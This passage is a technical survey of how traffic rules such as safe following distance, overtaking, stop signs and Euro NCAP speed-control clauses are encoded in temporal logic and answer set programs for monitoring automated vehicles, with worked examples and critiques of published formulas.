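Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, translated these rules into STL. For following distance alone, the formula has this outline:

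G ((safe ∧ X ¬safe) → X response)

Under RSS, the required response must begin whenever the distance goes from safe in one state to unsafe in the next. During the response time, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than b_max. A car can therefore be too close without breaking the rule if it responds as required.

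The rule is triggered by a change from safe to unsafe, so it would never trigger on a recording that starts with two cars already too close. Hekmatnejad and colleagues added a clause for this case, and another for when the lateral and longitudinal distances become unsafe at the same instant. That practically never happens in continuous time, but a monitor samples the trace at intervals, and the team saw it happen many times with a sample every 0.1 seconds. In the recorded highway traffic they selected, human drivers did not often violate the rules, assuming a response time of 0.5 seconds.

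### The same two cars under different assumptions

For two cars travelling at the same speed, the formulas and rules of thumb give these minimum gaps:

| Condition | Response time, acceleration and braking | Gap at 50 km/h | Gap at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula of Rizaldi and colleagues | 1 s; none; both cars 8 m/s² | 13.9 m | 27.8 m |
| RSS, values of Reimann and colleagues | 0.6 s; 5 m/s²; rear car 6, front car 8 m/s² | 20.9 m | 48.3 m |
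| Half the speedometer | none stated | 25 m | 50 m |
| Two-second gap | none stated | 27.8 m | 55.6 m |
| RSS, values of Hekmatnejad and colleagues | 0.5 s; 5.5 m/s²; rear car 4, front car 10 m/s² | 32.6 m | 92.5 m |

The StVO does not specify whether a 25-metre gap is sufficient at 50 km/h. The gap is sufficient under the formula of Rizaldi and colleagues and under Reimann and colleagues' version of RSS. It also exactly meets the "half the speedometer" rule, under which the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. It is too short under the two-second rule and under Hekmatnejad and colleagues' version of RSS.

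At 100 km/h, Hekmatnejad and colleagues' values require more than three times the distance that Rizaldi and colleagues do, although the response time is only half as long. The assumed acceleration accounts for about 21 metres. At 5.5 m/s², a car would go from rest to 100 km/h in about 5 seconds, and few cars could still accelerate that hard when already travelling at 100 km/h. Most of the remaining difference comes from the braking rates. Their effect is easier to see in the formula of Rizaldi and colleagues, with both cars at 100 km/h and a reaction time of 1 second:

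| Ego vehicle brakes at | Vehicle in front brakes at | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 12.0 m |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 27.8 m |
| 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 27.8 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43.9 m |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 76.0 m |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 85.6 m |

A wet road that reduced both cars' braking from 8 to 4 m/s² would not change the minimum gap. If only the ego vehicle's braking fell to 4 m/s², the gap would have to grow from 27.8 to 76 metres. This makes it hard to choose the braking rates, because engineers can measure the ego vehicle's rate but have to guess the rate of the vehicle in front.

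### Which vehicle is in front

These formulas assume that the program has already identified the vehicle in front. On an ordinary stretch of road, this is usually the nearest vehicle ahead in the same lane. Where a lane splits, the vehicle in front depends on which branch the ego vehicle will take. *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small example.

The ego vehicle is travelling at 5 m/s and will reach the split in one second. Just beyond the split, each lane has a car 5.5 metres ahead of the ego vehicle. The left car is travelling at 5 m/s and the right car at 2 m/s. The rule requires a TTC of more than two seconds. If the ego vehicle goes left, it never catches up with the car ahead, so the rule holds. If it goes right, it closes in at 3 m/s and would hit the car ahead after about 1.8 seconds, which breaks the rule.

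The MakSafe software forecasts each option separately and reports a result for each, whereas a program that checked only the ego vehicle's current lane would detect no vehicle in front and report no problem. MakSafe also counts an oncoming vehicle as being in front if that vehicle is about to enter the ego vehicle's lane. If the ego vehicle slows to 2 m/s in the example, it no longer reaches the split within two seconds, and neither car counts as being in front.

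The forecast assumes that all other vehicles keep their present acceleration, and Labzhaniia and colleagues state that the verdicts hold only under this assumption. If the left car in the example instead braked immediately at 4 m/s², it would stop after 3.1 metres, and the ego vehicle would hit it after about 1.7 seconds. RSS allows for such sudden braking, so with Hekmatnejad and colleagues' values it would require a gap of 9.4 metres instead of the available 5.5. The left lane would also fail a two-second gap rule, because the ego vehicle covers 5.5 metres in 1.1 seconds. A record that gives only "two seconds" therefore omits the more important part of the definition, which is how the time is calculated.

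### Scenarios built on one definition of danger

ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated driving, includes a catalogue of critical scenarios. Reimann and colleagues formalised the 24 that concern disturbances from other traffic on highways. Each scenario combines a type of road section (main roadway, merge zone or departure zone), a manoeuvre by the vehicle under test (keeping or changing its lane) and a manoeuvre by another vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, accelerating or decelerating).

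The team built the formulas from interchangeable modules. Each scenario starts with a short period without danger on the right kind of road section. The two vehicles then behave as described until danger arises. All the scenarios use the same danger module, which holds when both RSS distances stay too short for at least a set time. To use TTC instead, an engineer would need to replace only that module.

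Reimann and colleagues tested the formulas on highD, a set of drone recordings from German highways. They selected 32,398 recordings of pairs of cars in which danger arose after a safe start. A strict reading of the standard, which describes acceleration and deceleration as differences in speed between the two vehicles, matched 74.2% of them. When the team also counted a vehicle that was actually speeding up or slowing down, the share rose to 93.5%, and looser conditions on the vehicles' relative positions raised it to 96.1%.

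False positives were impossible because the team had used the same definition of danger to select the recordings. The result shows that the scenarios cover nearly all the situations that RSS classifies as dangerous, but it does not show that those situations were actually dangerous.

Other definitions of danger give very different counts. Reimann and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same dataset that counted 144 dangerous cut-ins when danger meant a TTC below 4 seconds, and 7,219 when it meant a gap of less than 2 seconds. Their strict definition gave 4,091, and the loosest gave 9,364, partly because it also counts vehicles that move into the lane behind the car under test.

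### The UK Highway Code as database queries

In *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021) turned clauses of the UK Highway Code into assertions, conditions that a computer can mark as pass or fail. They stored the positions of vehicles and lanes in a database and wrote the assertions as queries. For each clause, they wrote a question about observable behaviour, then expressed it in logic and reviewed the result by hand.

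Rule 163 tells drivers not to get too close to the vehicle they intend to overtake. This can be checked by testing whether the gap is below a set distance when the car starts to cross the centre line. The rule doesn't give a distance, so Harper and colleagues chose the car's full stopping distance, based on a table in the Code. Their formula gives about 76 metres at 100 km/h. This assumes the vehicle ahead could stop instantly, so many drivers who overtake a moving car would probably fail the test.

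Rule 162 requires the road to be "sufficiently clear ahead" before overtaking. To make this measurable, the team had to model the whole manoeuvre, from pulling out to cutting back in. They then simulated a car passing a parked vehicle at 25 mph while another car approached at the same speed. The pass was safe when the oncoming car was 76 metres away at the start of the overtaking, but 58 metres led to a near miss and 36 metres to a collision.

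The verdict depended on the driving style that the assertion assumed. A relaxed style needs so much room that all three runs failed. With the medium style, which the simulated car used, only the safe pass met the condition. An aggressive style needs only 40 metres, so the near miss also met the condition. This is a problem for any outside observer who can measure the distance but does not know the car's driving style.

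The timing of the check also matters. In a video of a human driver overtaking, an oncoming car came into view about six seconds into the manoeuvre, after a dip and a slight bend had hidden it. Three of the team's four safety checks then changed from pass to fail. A check at the start would have found the road clear. The video contained no speed data, so the team assumed everyone was driving at the speed limit.

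Some clauses cannot be turned into observable conditions. Rule 163 also tells drivers not to assume that they can follow another vehicle that is overtaking. Harper and colleagues did not encode such clauses because a program would need access to the driver's reasoning to check them.

### Whose judgement the threshold represents

One objection is that a fixed threshold replaces legal judgement with an engineer's. A court can consider the weather, the traffic and what the driver could see, but a program uses only the inputs it is given. Rizaldi and Althoff argue in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* that a vehicle that provably always satisfies the formalised rules cannot be held responsible for a collision. If courts accepted this, whoever chose the braking rates would have partly decided liability in advance. For example, at 100 km/h, a car following 40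 metres behind another is far enough away according to Rizaldi and colleagues' formula, but too close under either set of RSS values.

The usual reply is that the software contains a threshold anyway, because any automated car that follows another has to keep some distance, even if nobody has written that distance down, as in a learned controller. Lawyers and regulators can at least dispute a published formula.

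This is a good argument for stating the threshold, but it doesn't entitle the engineer to decide what the law means. A monitor's limit is a claim about what the law requires, so it needs better support than the distance a controller keeps, which is a design choice. The objection is also weaker against a formula than against a single number, because a formula can account for speed and grip. It still applies to circumstances the formula leaves out, such as a driver ahead who has been braking erratically.

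For recorded drives, a monitor could evaluate the rule with both lenient and strict values. At 100 km/h, a gap below 27.8 metres is too short by every measure in the first table above, and a gap over 92.5 metres is long enough by all of them. For gaps in between, the monitor could report which assumptions would make the gap too short and leave the judgement to a person. A moving car can't wait for that judgement and must act on one value. The most cautious value would encourage other drivers to cut in on a busy motorway, because it leaves a gap of more than 90 metres.

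## Writing the rules in temporal logic

After defining a measurable condition for each vague term, an engineer still has to combine the conditions into a formula that matches the rule's timing and exceptions. A misplaced operator, such as an "always" that wrongly includes or excludes a condition, can cause the checker to flag a legal manoeuvre as a violation or miss an illegal one.

### Rules about order

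Some traffic rules concern only the order in which things happen. Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll (2019), in *From Specifications to Behavior*, wrote the Vienna Convention's ban on overtaking on the right in plain LTL. Each state of their traces records whether the ego vehicle is behind, in front of, to the left of or to the right of one other vehicle. Their formula is:

¬congested → G ¬(behind ∧ X (behind U (right U front)))

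The outer brackets contain the forbidden sequence. The ego vehicle is behind the other vehicle, may stay there for any number of states, then drives along its right side for any number of states and ends up in front. Because of the initial "behind", a car that was already on the right when the trace began does not count as overtaking. The team tested the formula on short invented traces, including these:

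| Trace | Verdict |
|---|---|
| behind, behind, left, front | satisfied |
| behind, behind, right, behind | satisfied |
| right, right, front, front | satisfied |
| behind, right, right, front | violated |
| behind, right, right, behind, right, front | violated |

All five verdicts are correct, but the formula could give wrong verdicts on a longer trace. The condition "congested" stands outside the "always", so LTL evaluates it only in the first state. A drive that begins in a traffic jam is therefore exempt even after the jam clears, and a drive that begins on an open road never becomes exempt. This probably mattered little in the original work, which checked planned manoeuvres over a short horizon.

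In their 2020 rule set, Esterle and colleagues gave every rule the form G (premise → conclusion), which is evaluated again in each state. They split each rule into a premise and a conclusion, added the negation of each exception to the premise, and then broke both parts down into predicates. For example, with its exception included, the ban on passing on the right applies only when traffic is not dense, which they defined as fewer than eight vehicles within 20 metres.

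Even this version can raise a false alarm. Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car for a minute on an open road, traffic then becomes dense, and the ego vehicle legally passes on the right. In the first state traffic was not dense, and the forbidden sequence did follow, because "behind until right until front" can stretch over the whole minute. The formula reports a violation. It would be better to check the traffic density in the last state before the ego vehicle draws alongside:

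G (¬dense → ¬(behind ∧ X (right ∧ (right U front))))

This version gives the same verdicts on the five traces above if traffic is light throughout. It also requires at least one state on the right-hand side, which the original does not, because "right U front" is true whenever the ego vehicle is in front. If the states were so far apart that a trace jumped straight from "behind" to "front", the original would report overtaking on the right even if the ego vehicle had passed on the left.

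The 2020 set contains six rules:

| Rule | When it applies | What the ego vehicle must do |
|---|---|---|
| No passing on the right | outside dense traffic, special lanes and built-up areas (but including urban motorways) | not move from behind to in front along the right side |
| Safe lane change | while crossing a lane boundary | keep a safe distance from the vehicle behind |
| Speed advantage | when passing on the left | stay at least 10 km/h faster until it is in front |
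| Safe distance | always | keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead |
| Being overtaken | when another vehicle is close by on the left | not accelerate by more than 0.5 m/s² |
| Zipper merge | when a neighbouring lane ends | let one vehicle in |

The 10 km/h value comes from a court ruling about lorries, which the team applied to cars because it found no other figure. The team left the right-of-way and keep-right rules to be encoded in future work, and excluded pedestrians, cyclists, road signs and poor visibility.

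Esterle and colleagues then ran the rules on recorded traffic at a German and a Chinese merge. Drivers were closer than the safe distance for about 8% of the time in the German recordings and 4% in the Chinese ones. About a quarter of lane changes left too little room behind. This rate shows up only when violations are counted as a share of the time the rule's premise is true. A lane change makes the premise true for only an instant, so the violations almost vanish as a share of the whole recording. The team also used the results to find faulty predicates, since a rule that nearly everyone breaks is probably wrong.

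About 1% of the German vehicles and over 2% of the Chinese ones violated the zipper rule. The formula requires that, after the merge, the car that was directly ahead of the ego vehicle is no longer directly ahead. If the merging driver hangs back and joins behind the ego vehicle, the ego vehicle is counted as violating the rule, even if its driver had left a gap. Some of the reported violations could be such cases.

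### Looking backwards

"Next", "until", "always" and "eventually" describe the trace from the current point onward, but some definitions refer to earlier points. Euro NCAP's vehicle-assistance protocol, for example, uses a backward search to define when adaptive cruise control activates. The laboratory finds the first data point at which the filtered acceleration is below −1.5 m/s², then goes back to the point where the acceleration first crossed −0.2 m/s² for at least 0.3 seconds.

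Suppose the acceleration crosses −0.2 m/s² at 2.0 seconds and −1.5 m/s² at 2.6 seconds. The activation time is 2.0 seconds, but nobody could have known this at 2.0 seconds, because the car might have eased off again. Past-time operators can express such a condition from the point of view of the later state. Each one mirrors an operator that looks forward:

- "previously p" (P p): p held in the state before this one;
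- "once p" (O p): p holds now or held in some earlier state;
- "historically p" (H p): p holds now and held in every earlier state;
- "p since q" (p S q): q holds now or held in some earlier state, and p has held in every state after that, up to and including this one.

Let "braking" mean that the acceleration is below −0.2 m/s², and "hard_braking" that it is below −1.5 m/s². The search then becomes:

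hard_braking ∧ (braking S (braking ∧ P ¬braking ∧ G[0,0.3] braking))

The part "braking ∧ P ¬braking" is true only in a state where braking begins. The whole formula is true at 2.6 seconds because braking began at 2.0 seconds, lasted at least 0.3 seconds and has continued since. The formula yields only true or false, so a program that needs the activation time has to store it separately.

"Since" also clarifies what "first" means. Suppose the car had briefly slowed at −0.3 m/s² between 1.0 and 1.5 seconds, eased off, and then braked as before. "First crossed" could mean 1.0 seconds, the earliest crossing in the recording, or 2.0 seconds, the first crossing the laboratory finds when searching backwards. The phrase "going back" favours 2.0 seconds. The formula also gives 2.0 seconds, because the braking that began at 1.0 seconds did not continue. With "once" instead of "since", the earlier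 dip would be enough to satisfy the formula.

### From paragraph to formula in four steps

Past-time operators express an exception in the safe-distance rule of Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. The team divides the translation into four steps:

1. Extract the rule from statutes, court decisions and legal commentaries.
2. Restate it precisely in ordinary language, including the situations in which it applies.
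3. Define the predicates and functions it needs.
4. Combine them into a formula that matches the restatement.

Lawyers can check the restatement without reading any logic. This matters because user studies have cast doubt on how well people can interpret STL formulas, as Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) note in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*.

The safe-distance rule comes from §4(1) of the StVO and the corresponding article of the Vienna Convention. The German paragraph also restricts when the driver in front may brake, so Maierhofer and colleagues made that a separate rule. Their safe-distance rule requires the ego vehicle to stay far enough behind every vehicle ahead in its lane to avoid a collision even if one or more of them suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, the ego vehicle must restore a safe distance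 within a fixed time after the cut-in began. The team set this time to 3 seconds.

The third step produces four predicates:

- same_lane: the two vehicles occupy at least one lane in common;
- ahead: the rear of the other vehicle is ahead of the ego vehicle's front bumper;
- cut_in: the other vehicle occupies more than one lane, including the ego vehicle's, and is heading towards the ego vehicle's lane;
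- safe_gap: the gap exceeds the difference between the two stopping distances.

With these shortened names, the formula is:

G ((same_lane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬O[0,3] (cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in)) → safe_gap)

In this formula, "cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in" is true only in the state where a cut-in begins. "O[0,3]" extends this to the following 3 seconds, and the negation suspends the rule for that time. Suppose both cars are travelling at 100 km/h and the other car begins to cut in at 10.0 seconds, leaving a gap of 6 metres. With the team's parameters, the safe gap at this speed is 10.2 metres. The ego vehicle has until 13.0 seconds to widen the gap by 4.2 metres, so it must drive on average 1.4 m/s slower than the other car.

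Without "P ¬cut_in", every state of the cut-in would restart the 3 seconds. A lorry that took 6 seconds to change lanes would then suspend the rule for 9 seconds. With "P ¬cut_in", the ego vehicle must have the full gap 3 seconds after the cut-in starts, even though the lorry is only halfway across. The ego vehicle also gets no grace period if the recording starts in the middle of a cut-in, because there is no earlier state in which "¬cut_in" could have held.

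The exemption exists because the ego vehicle doesn't control the other driver. *No More Traffic Tickets*, a later tutorial by Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues, holds that an automated vehicle can fully control its compliance unless other road users breach the rules. But the formula places no requirements on the ego vehicle during the 3 seconds, so the vehicle could even speed up towards the car that has just cut in without violating it.

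Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, each recorded for several seconds on German highways. Only 62.92% kept the safe distance throughout, 77.92% obeyed the rule on speed limits and 36.56% obeyed every rule checked. The distance rule was lenient because the team assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 10 m/s². The required distance was therefore 10.2 metres, well below the 27.8 metres that Rizaldi and colleagues' assumptions give at the same speed. Counting by vehicle lowers the share that kept the safe distance, because a vehicle fails if the gap is too short in a single state.

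Three other rules, on stopping, reversing and forming an emergency lane, had a compliance rate of 100%, but none of those situations occurred in the recordings. The result therefore shows that the formulas raise no false alarms in ordinary traffic, but not that they would detect a violation.

### A stop sign and a yellow light

Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, applied the same four steps to junctions. The sign itself, as they translate it, requires drivers to stop and give way. Their restatement of the duty to stop adds a place and a duration: the ego vehicle must stand in front of the stop line for at least 3 seconds before it enters the intersection. The 3 seconds are a parameter that the team chose. "Standing" means a speed of at most 0.1 m/s, and "line_ahead" means that the stop line is in front of the car and less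 than a metre away. In shortened form:

G ((passing_line ∧ stop_sign ∧ ¬traffic_light) → O G[0,3] (line_ahead ∧ standing))

When the car passes the line, the formula requires an earlier state from which the car stood at the line for 3 seconds. The line must stay ahead of the car for all 3 seconds, so that period must have ended before the car passed it.

The team defines "passing_line" as "line_ahead ∧ X ¬line_ahead", so its value at the end of a recording depends on how "next" (X) is defined there. Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll repeated the last state indefinitely and warned that this could cause inaccuracies. Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, instead make "next" false in the last state and define a weaker version that is true there. If a recording ends while a car is still rolling up to the line, repeating the last state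 and using the ordinary "next" both give the sensible result that the car has not passed it. The weaker version would count the car as having passed without stopping.

"Once" causes a further problem on long traces because it accepts any earlier stop. If the ego vehicle stops correctly at one junction and drives straight through the next stop sign, the stop at the first junction satisfies the formula at the second. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each evaluated scenario contains only one intersection. For a trace of a whole drive, "since" can tie the stop to the right line:

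line_ahead S G[0,3] (line_ahead ∧ standing)

This requires the line to have been ahead continuously since the stop, which rules out a stop at an earlier junction.

About 90% of vehicles recorded at two German intersections complied with the stop rule. Some of the others rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just after it. Most of the vehicles never passed the stop sign and so satisfied the rule automatically, which means compliance was lower among those that did pass it. If, for example, one vehicle in five had passed the sign, half of those would have broken the rule.

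The traffic-light rule in the same set forbids the ego vehicle to cross on yellow if it can stop before the intersection without braking harder than 4 m/s². The published premise contains this condition:

yellow ∧ (can_stop S ¬yellow)

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h and is 40 metres from the intersection when the light turns yellow. It needs about 24 metres to stop, so it must not cross. If it keeps its speed, then after 16 metres it can no longer stop in time. "can_stop" becomes false, and with it the whole condition. Read literally, the formula therefore reports no violation when the car crosses on yellow a moment later. What matters is whether the car could have stopped when the light changed:

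yellow S (yellow ∧ P ¬yellow ∧ can_stop)

In simulated traffic, about 18% of vehicles violated the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late. That figure would not include cars that had room to stop but drove through on yellow at full speed.

### Which logic to use

LTL is enough for rules about order, such as the ban on overtaking on the right, and for rules about single states, such as keeping a safe distance. It cannot directly express a duration, so both Maierhofer teams used MTL. At a fixed sampling rate, a chain of "next" operators can express a duration in LTL, but at 25 states per second, 3 seconds of standing at a stop line would take 75 operators, and the formula would be wrong if the rate changed.

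Adding time bounds is enough if the monitor only has to give a yes-or-no verdict. STL helps when the size of a violation matters, as in motion planning. Halder and colleagues point out that the true-or-false values of standard LTL give an optimisation algorithm little guidance, because it has to determine which of two bad options is worse.

In STL, a predicate states that some function of the signals is at least zero, as in the definitions that accompany *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark. The function's value is the predicate's robustness. Halder and colleagues give rules for computing the robustness of a whole formula. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "always" takes the smallest value over all states, and "eventually" takes the largest.

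As an example, take "always keep a safe gap" with the parameters from the interstate rule. The function is the actual gap minus the safe gap. The car in front slows from 100 to 90 km/h, and the ego vehicle reacts late:

| Time | Ego vehicle | Car in front | Actual gap | Safe gap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100 km/h | 100 km/h | 18.0 m | 10.2 m | +7.8 m |
| 1 s | 100 km/h | 95 km/h | 17.3 m | 13.8 m | +3.5 m |
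| 2 s | 100 km/h | 90 km/h | 15.2 m | 17.2 m | −2.0 m |
| 3 s | 90 km/h | 90 km/h | 13.8 m | 9.0 m | +4.8 m |

The robustness is the smallest difference, −2.0 metres. The rule is broken at 2 seconds, although the actual gap is shortest at 3 seconds, when the ego vehicle has matched the other car's speed.

This score does not reflect how long a violation lasts, so a gap that was 2 metres too short for a whole minute would also score −2.0. Halder and colleagues therefore propose a measure that combines the size of a violation with its timing, and they list many other variants from earlier work.

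A rule's premise also affects its robustness. The robustness of "if p, then q" is the larger of the robustness of "not p" and that of q. Suppose the other car overlaps the ego vehicle's lane by only 0.3 metres, giving the premise "same lane" a robustness of 0.3, while the gap is 2 metres too short. The rule then has a robustness of −0.3, because moving 0.3 metres sideways would end the duty to keep the gap. Two violations with equally short gaps can therefore have very different scores, and a program that ranks them has to take this into account.

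### Euro NCAP's speed-control clauses

The speed-control clauses selected earlier need both time bounds and past-time operators. In the formulas below, "limit" is the speed limit known to the car, "set" is the set speed and "speed" is the car's current speed. Euro NCAP bases the set speed on the speedometer, so "speed" should also be the speedometer reading. A car can earn points even if its speedometer reads up to 5 km/h too high, so comparing the set speed with a satellite measurement could introduce an error of up to 5 km/h.

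Clause 1.3.1 recommends that the system adopt a new set speed, or offer it to the driver, within 5 seconds of a change in the limit:

G (limit_changed → F[0,5] (adopts ∨ offers))

"limit_changed" is true in a state whose limit differs from the previous state's. "adopts" is true when the system takes over a new set speed for the current limit, with or without the driver's confirmation. If "adopts" only required a set speed within 10 km/h of the limit, a system that stayed at 80 km/h after the limit dropped from 80 to 70 km/h would wrongly count as having adopted the new limit.

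The same clause allows an offset from the known limit of at most 10 km/h in either direction. The obvious formula is:

G (|set − limit| ≤ 10)

If the limit falls from 80 to 50 km/h while the set speed is 80, the difference jumps to 30 km/h. The formula is then false in the state where the limit changes, even though the system still has 5 seconds to respond. No set speed is within 10 km/h of both limits, so the system would have to change the set speed at the same instant as the limit changes. A test with a drop from 80 to 70 would not reveal the contradiction, because a set speed of 80 is still close enough to 70.

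One repair is to suspend the bound for 5 seconds after each change:

G (H[0,5] ¬limit_changed → |set − limit| ≤ 10)

This works if the system adopts the new speed in time. But the system may also just offer it, and the driver may ignore the offer. The set speed then stays at 80, and after 5 seconds the formula reports an excessive offset, although the system has done what the clause asks. It is better to apply the bound only once the system has adopted a set speed for the current limit:

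G ((¬limit_changed S adopts) → |set − limit| ≤ 10)

The three formulas give these verdicts when the limit falls from 80 to 50 km/h:

| What the system does | Always within 10 km/h | Bound suspended for 5 seconds | Bound applies since adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| adopts 50 after 4 seconds | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| offers 50 after 4 seconds, and the driver ignores it | violated | violated | satisfied |
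| adopts 65 after 4 seconds | violated | violated | violated |
| nothing | violated | violated | satisfied |

In the last row, the system has missed the 5-second deadline but hasn't chosen a bad offset. The deadline formula already covers this fault, so the offset formula doesn't need to. The two verdicts should also stay separate because the deadline is only a recommendation, whereas the offset "may not be larger" than the maximum. Euro NCAP gives that maximum as "10 km/h (5 mph)", but 5 mph is only about 8 km/h, so a monitor needs a different bound in countries that post limits in miles per hour.

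Clause 1.3.2 applies when the new set speed is below the car's current speed. The function "shall start reducing" the car's speed to the new value, "or shall initiate a warning no later than 30s" after the new value takes effect. If the deadline covers both options, the formula is:

G (set_below_speed → F[0,30] (slows ∨ warns))

If it covers only the warning, the formula is:

G (set_below_speed → (F slows ∨ F[0,30] warns))

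"set_below_speed" is true in the state in which the new set speed takes effect. Suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h when its set speed drops to 50 km/h. The function gives no warning and begins to slow the car only after 40 seconds. With a deadline shared by the warning and the slowing, the car violates the clause after 30 seconds. With a deadline only for the warning, it complies because it eventually slows down. If the recording had stopped after 35 seconds, the verdict with the warning-only deadline would depend on the convention for the end of a trace. Repeating the last state forever would give a violation, whereas a monitor that allowed for later driving would report "undecided".

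The grammar slightly favours applying the deadline only to the warning, because the warning has its own "shall" and the 30 seconds come directly after it. But on that reading, no recording could prove a breach. "Shall start reducing" could also mean at once, in which case a car that waited 10 seconds before slowing down would be in breach unless it also gave a warning. The shared deadline is probably the most sensible choice for a monitor. An engineer should record it as an interpretation and ask Euro NCAP about any car whose result depends on it.

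"Slows" needs a threshold too. The clause gives none, but an engineer could borrow the −0.2 m/s² for 0.3 seconds from the definition of cruise-control activation. The acceleration alone does not reveal whether the function or the driver slowed the car, so the monitor also needs the brake-pedal signal. Finally, the duty should lapse if the driver brakes below the new set speed or raises it again before the 30 seconds are up. One more condition covers both cases:

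G (set_below_speed → F[0,30] (slows ∨ warns ∨ speed ≤ set))

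## Writing the rules as an answer set program

In a temporal formula, each exception makes the premise longer. The safe-distance rule for interstates needs a nested condition for just one exception, the cut-in. An answer set program splits the same content into many short rules, and an engineer can often add an exception without changing the existing ones.

### From sensor readings to a named violation

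Klampfl and Wotawa (2024), in *Leveraging Answer Set Programming for Continuous Monitoring, Fault Detection, and Explanation*, built a monitor for automated lane keeping systems with Clingo, a widely used ASP solver. Small functions called adaptors turn each sensor reading into a fact, so a speed of 130 km/h becomes "speed(130)". The design resembles an earlier compliance monitor by Jahaj, Klampfl and Wotawa (2024), in *Knowledge-Based Monitoring for Checking Law and Regulation Compliance*. The solver then combines these facts with the encoded requirements. With a shortened predicate name, the rule for speed limits is:

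```
overspeeding :- speed(V), max_speed(M), V > M.
```

If the car is travelling at 135 km/h where the maximum is 130, the program derives "overspeeding". This conclusion identifies the fault, and the facts that triggered the rule explain it. To include the speed and the limit in the report, a programmer can use "violation(overspeeding,V,M)" as the conclusion instead.

Speed limits also show why defaults matter. On an Austrian motorway the limit is 130 km/h unless a sign shows a different one. Klampfl and Wotawa's list of requirements has one rule for signs and another for the general limit, with nothing to connect them. Under a sign that permits 140 km/h, a car doing 135 would obey the first rule and break the second. The team's unit tests include a 140 km/h sign and they all passed, so the code probably handles this case in a way that the printed rules omit. One way is to make the general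 limit a default:

```
limit(L)     :- sign(L).
limit(L)     :- general_limit(L), not sign_seen.
sign_seen    :- sign(L).
overspeeding :- speed(V), limit(L), V > L.
```

With the facts "speed(135)", "general_limit(130)" and "sign(140)", the only limit is 140, so the program does not derive "overspeeding". Without "sign(140)", "sign_seen" no longer follows, so the general limit of 130 applies and the program derives "overspeeding".

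Missing data can still cause a rule to fail. In Klampfl and Wotawa's introductory example, the duty to stop follows from the colour of the traffic light, so the program cannot derive it if the camera cannot see the light. The earlier "must_stop" rule avoids this problem because it requires only that a light be present, which a map can show.

### Right of way, with time as an argument

The facts so far describe a single moment. Right of way often depends on who arrived first, so the facts also need times. Karimi and Duggirala (2020), in *Formalizing traffic rules for uncontrolled intersections*, encoded the rules in California's driver handbook for junctions without stop or yield signs. They rewrote each sentence in "if … then" form, turned it into a first-order formula and then into Clingo code. According to the handbook, a driver must yield to a vehicle that arrived earlier, and to a vehicle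 on the right that arrived at the same time. A simplified version of these two rules, with three cars, looks like this:

```
arrived(a,4).   arrived(b,4).   arrived(c,7).
right_of(b,a).
yields(V,W)  :- arrived(V,T1), arrived(W,T2), T2 < T1.
yields(V,W)  :- arrived(V,T), arrived(W,T), right_of(W,V).
must_wait(V) :- yields(V,W).
may_go(V)    :- arrived(V,T), not must_wait(V).
```

Cars a and b reach the junction in time step 4, with b on a's right, and c follows in step 7. Before solving, Clingo grounds the program by replacing the variables with actual cars and times. If it blindly tried three cars and 100 time steps in the first "yields" rule, it would create 3 × 3 × 100 × 100 = 90,000 copies. Instead it starts from the arrival facts, and only two copies pass the comparison of times:

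```
yields(c,a) :- arrived(c,7), arrived(a,4).
yields(c,b) :- arrived(c,7), arrived(b,4).
```

The other "yields" rule leaves one copy, in which a yields to b. The program derives that a and c must wait. It cannot derive that b must wait, so b may go. These conclusions form the only answer set. Clingo can find it without search, by working through the rules in order, because no conclusion depends on its own negation.

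Grounding takes much more time and memory when facts accumulate. Ten vehicles recorded for a minute at ten states per second produce 6,000 speed facts, and a rule that compares any two of them can have up to 36 million copies. Karimi and Duggirala avoid this by storing events, such as arriving, signalling, entering and leaving, instead of a continuous record. They also delete a vehicle's events once it has left the junction. Since a junction can hold only a limited number of vehicles, the program's size is limited too. The rules take about 150 lines. They used them to control cars in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, which ran at about 40 frames per second on a laptop with 120 vehicles on the map.

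The handbook's terms had to be made precise here too. A vehicle is "on the right" if its road meets the ego vehicle's at an angle between 30 and 150 degrees, measured counterclockwise. Two vehicles arrive "at the same time" if they arrive in the same time step, so the result depends on the step length. Yielding to a vehicle already in the junction requires a car to wait only if their paths overlap, which the program works out from the turn signals.

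At a T-junction, traffic on the through road goes first even if a car on the side road is to its right. Karimi and Duggirala formalise each type of junction separately instead of making this an exception to the right-hand rule.

The right-hand rule also doesn't determine who goes first when four cars arrive from four directions in the same time step. Each has another car on its right, so the program derives that all four must wait. The handbook sentence has the same gap, which human drivers get around with a wave or a flash of the headlights. A controller needs a tie-break, and a monitor without one would report a violation by whichever car moved first, because Karimi and Duggirala define a violation as entering the junction one step after the program required the vehicle to stop.

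The team judged the encoding by watching the simulated traffic. For future work, they propose counting false positives and false negatives, with legislators, lawyers and police deciding what the handbook means.

### Encoding the acoustic warning

Euro NCAP's acoustic-warning clause suits ASP because it has a default, the duty to warn when the function is not able to hold the set speed, and two exceptions, for a deliberate driver action and for systems that brake actively. With one time step per second, the clause becomes:

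```
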